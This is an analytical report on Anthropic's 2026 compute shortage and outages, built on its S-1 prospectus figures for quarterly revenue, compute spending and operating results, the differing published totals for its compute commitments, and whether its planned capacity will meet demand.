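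The failure came at about six in the evening in California and the middle of the night in Europe, so a rush of American and European customers is an unlikely cause. The Sonnet 4.5 shortage in January and the long February outages began during working hours on both continents. Several models also failed at once, which suggests a fault in something they share, although a shortage on one model can spread when customers switch to others.

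An overloaded model can also interrupt an agent that is using a different one. Claude Code can have a model check whether an action is safe, so the programmer doesn't have to approve every command. If the checking model is overloaded, the agent can't continue on its own, even though the model writing the code still works. An agent left running overnight may stop at the first command that needs a check.

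### What the accounts show about demand

Anthropic's finances are better evidence about the shortage than its incident records. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures, and by 17 November the company had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the quarterly figures are unaudited.

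| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Not given | about $3.3 billion | about 70 cents | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | loss of $0.6 billion |

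The first row is the first-half totals minus the second quarter. Its revenue agrees with the $4.73 billion that Fortune (2026) reported in August from documents for investors. The compute figure is less exact because it relies on the rounded half-year bill of $8.9 billion in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

These results make it possible to check the run-rate figures that Anthropic published in the spring. Its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April. If a quantity grows smoothly from a to b, its average is (b − a) / ln(b / a), where ln is the natural logarithm. The average run rate for the first quarter was therefore about

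(30 − 9) / ln(30 / 9) ≈ $17.4 billion a year,

which comes to $4.4 billion for the quarter. Actual revenue was about 8% higher. A small difference in that direction is to be expected, because a company usually works out its run rate from recent weeks, and the figure lags behind when sales are growing quickly.

So Anthropic had not exaggerated its growth in the spring. But the comparison doesn't settle OpenAI's complaint about sales through Amazon and Google, because both figures may include those sales at full price.

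Anthropic's forecasts for the second quarter were much more accurate than those for the first. It expected revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026), and took in 6% more. Some of the improvement must be because the quarter was already under way when Anthropic made the forecast.

Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, compared with the 78% a quarter needed for the tenfold annual growth Amodei had planned for. But demand remained far above the planned level. Tenfold annual growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025 would have brought in about $9.6 billion in the third quarter, and actual revenue was about 1.8 times that. The chips Anthropic had ordered for the original plan would still have been far too few, unless each one could serve many more customers than expected.

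Most of the extra demand probably came from existing customers. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which roughly means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over twelve months.

### Why growth slowed

A shortage could have slowed growth, as SemiAnalysis had forecast in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave other reasons: people had disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, some customers objected to how Fable retained their data, and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less in the summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

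Price cuts explain a little more of the slowdown in revenue growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced the increase in revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%, still far below the second quarter's 144%.

Anthropic's accounts don't rule out that it lost some sales because it lacked chips. Its spending on compute rose by 77% in the third quarter and its sales by only 47%, which seems to count against a shortage, but it paid more for some of that compute, so its capacity grew by less than 77%. If half the third-quarter spending went on chips at double the normal price, and none of the second-quarter spending did, capacity grew by only about a third. Mowshowitz's explanation still fits better with what the company did in July, when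 it kept Claude Code's weekly limits 50% higher to hold on to subscribers.

### The price of short-term compute

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on short-term compute purchases and charges for matching employees' charitable donations. It bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The donation-matching charges were $2.0 billion and non-cash.

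Only the extra price of the short-term compute counts towards the loss, because Anthropic would have had to pay something for those chips anyway. If short-term compute costs p times as much as the long-term kind, buying the same capacity in advance would have saved

5.0 × (1 − 1/p) billion dollars.

The saving is $2.5 billion at double the price and about $0.6 billion at a price only 13% higher. Even the smaller saving is enough to remove the loss, so Anthropic's explanation is believable, although the donation charges alone were also larger than the loss.

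Excluding the donation charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. This was down from 19% in the second quarter, a fall the company attributed mainly to short-term compute. Nearly all of the $23.3 billion net loss came from an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors could convert into shares, so the loss is a poor measure of the cost of running Claude.

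The $5.0 billion was about half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares it with the $5,028 million of revenue that SpaceX's accounts attribute to an unnamed "Customer B" in the same three months. Bloomberg had reported that Customer B was Anthropic. The two amounts match closely, but neither company has confirmed that they refer to the same purchases. The $1.25 billion a month that the companies agreed in May comes to only $3.75 billion for the quarter, so if the whole $5.0 billion went to SpaceX, later agreements must have added the rest.

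An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that an AI company whose compute arrives too late can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere. Anthropic limited usage in March. By the third quarter it relied much more on buying compute elsewhere, so customers noticed the shortage less and it showed up in the company's costs instead. The analyst thought Anthropic had some cushion, but not an unlimited one.

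### How much of the compute served customers

Downing reports from the prospectus that Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 on serving customers. This fits Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving tokens, which is 27% of the $8.9 billion bill. Kahn's $9.7 billion for research and development is more than the whole bill, so it must include costs other than compute. On Downing's figures, research and other internal uses took roughly $6 billion to $6.5 billion of compute.

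Anthropic could therefore have relieved a shortage for customers by doing less research, as Willison suggested in July. If it had moved a tenth of that spending, customers would have had about a quarter more compute. But that would have slowed work on new models while customers were also complaining about the quality of the existing ones.

Anthropic's employees use Claude heavily too. In one project described by Willison, agents rewrote Bun, a program that Claude Code runs on, in another programming language. They read 72 billion tokens from the cache and 5.9 billion others, and wrote 690 million. At API prices this would have cost about $165,000. That is tiny compared with a quarterly bill of $9.9 billion, but it was only one project, and Anthropic's staff don't have to pay for their tokens.

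EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that customers who pay by use supplied $26.3 billion, or 79%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. Anthropic has a financial reason to protect pay-by-use customers in a shortage. Pro subscribers also pay by the token when they buy credits for Fable.

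### Why the published commitments differ

News reports gave very different totals for what Anthropic had promised to spend on future compute. Anthropic had left the total blank in its October prospectus, so readers added up the parts themselves, and they did not all include the same parts.

| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $530 billion | Parekh (2026), in *AI* | Data-centre leases, as reported before the prospectus came out |
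| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments in the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September and leases that had not started |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's November amendment and is the most complete for contracts with a fixed price. It excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for compute without a fixed dollar commitment, which Anthropic will pay for as the capacity arrives. Forlini's $125–150 billion looks like an earlier estimate for the same arrangements. If so, her total includes compute that the $895.4 billion excludes, and the difference between them would not show how much Anthropic had added.

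The total also depends on the cut-off date. By 30 June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). A total that included only leases already in use would omit all of these, and one that stopped in June would omit everything signed later. The rise from about $800 billion to $895.4 billion within a week therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic bought $95 billion of compute in that time. Its commitment to Google's cloud rose only from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

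Even the largest total, $895.4 billion, is a poor measure of how many chips Anthropic will have soon. Only $69.8 billion, about 8%, falls due in the twelve months after September, and roughly half is for 2031 to 2045.

Spread evenly, the near-term bill of $69.8 billion comes to about $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's entire third-quarter revenue. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could pay even if growth slowed further. But it still faced the risk Amodei had described in February, of owing money for compute it didn't need.

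### Whether the new capacity will be enough

Anthropic plans to replace the expensive short-term compute with a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land, electricity and buildings. They also run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips in them. Anthropic secures the space early and decides on the chips later, when it has a better idea of how many it needs. This should make a shortage like that of spring 2026 less likely.

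About $213.8 billion of the commitments may never turn into capacity, because the contracts either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions such as the supplier raising money or getting permission to build. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building. In the amendment, Anthropic added a warning that capacity under contract "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers lose access to finance. Nearly all of the conditional spending falls after September 2027, so such failures would mostly affect capacity after that date.

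Parekh puts Anthropic's compute at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. The 2026 figure is higher than the 3 to 4 gigawatts that OpenAI predicted in April. If it is right, Anthropic's capacity grew to about 3.6 times its 2025 level, while its third-quarter revenue grew to twelve times that of a year earlier. Anthropic must then have earned far more from each chip, through more efficient software, a larger share of chips serving customers, or both.

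Anthropic's capacity is due to grow 1.9-fold in 2027. If demand keeps rising by 47% a quarter, it will be about 4.6 times as high after a year, and Anthropic would again have to serve more demand with each gigawatt, about 2.4 times as much. That may be possible, since the company has achieved larger gains before, but a delay at one or two big sites could bring back the limits of March. If growth slows instead, Anthropic could have more compute than it needs. Mowshowitz, however, expected it to need more than it had ordered.

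The earliest risk to Anthropic's capacity is losing the compute it buys from SpaceX. The two agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on compute from all its suppliers in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up this compute first, because of its price, when cheaper capacity arrives. But SpaceX can also end the agreements with 90 days' notice, which it can give from January 2027 on the first and from March on the second. Anthropic could therefore lose all of these chips by the end of May, well before much of the replacement capacity is ready.
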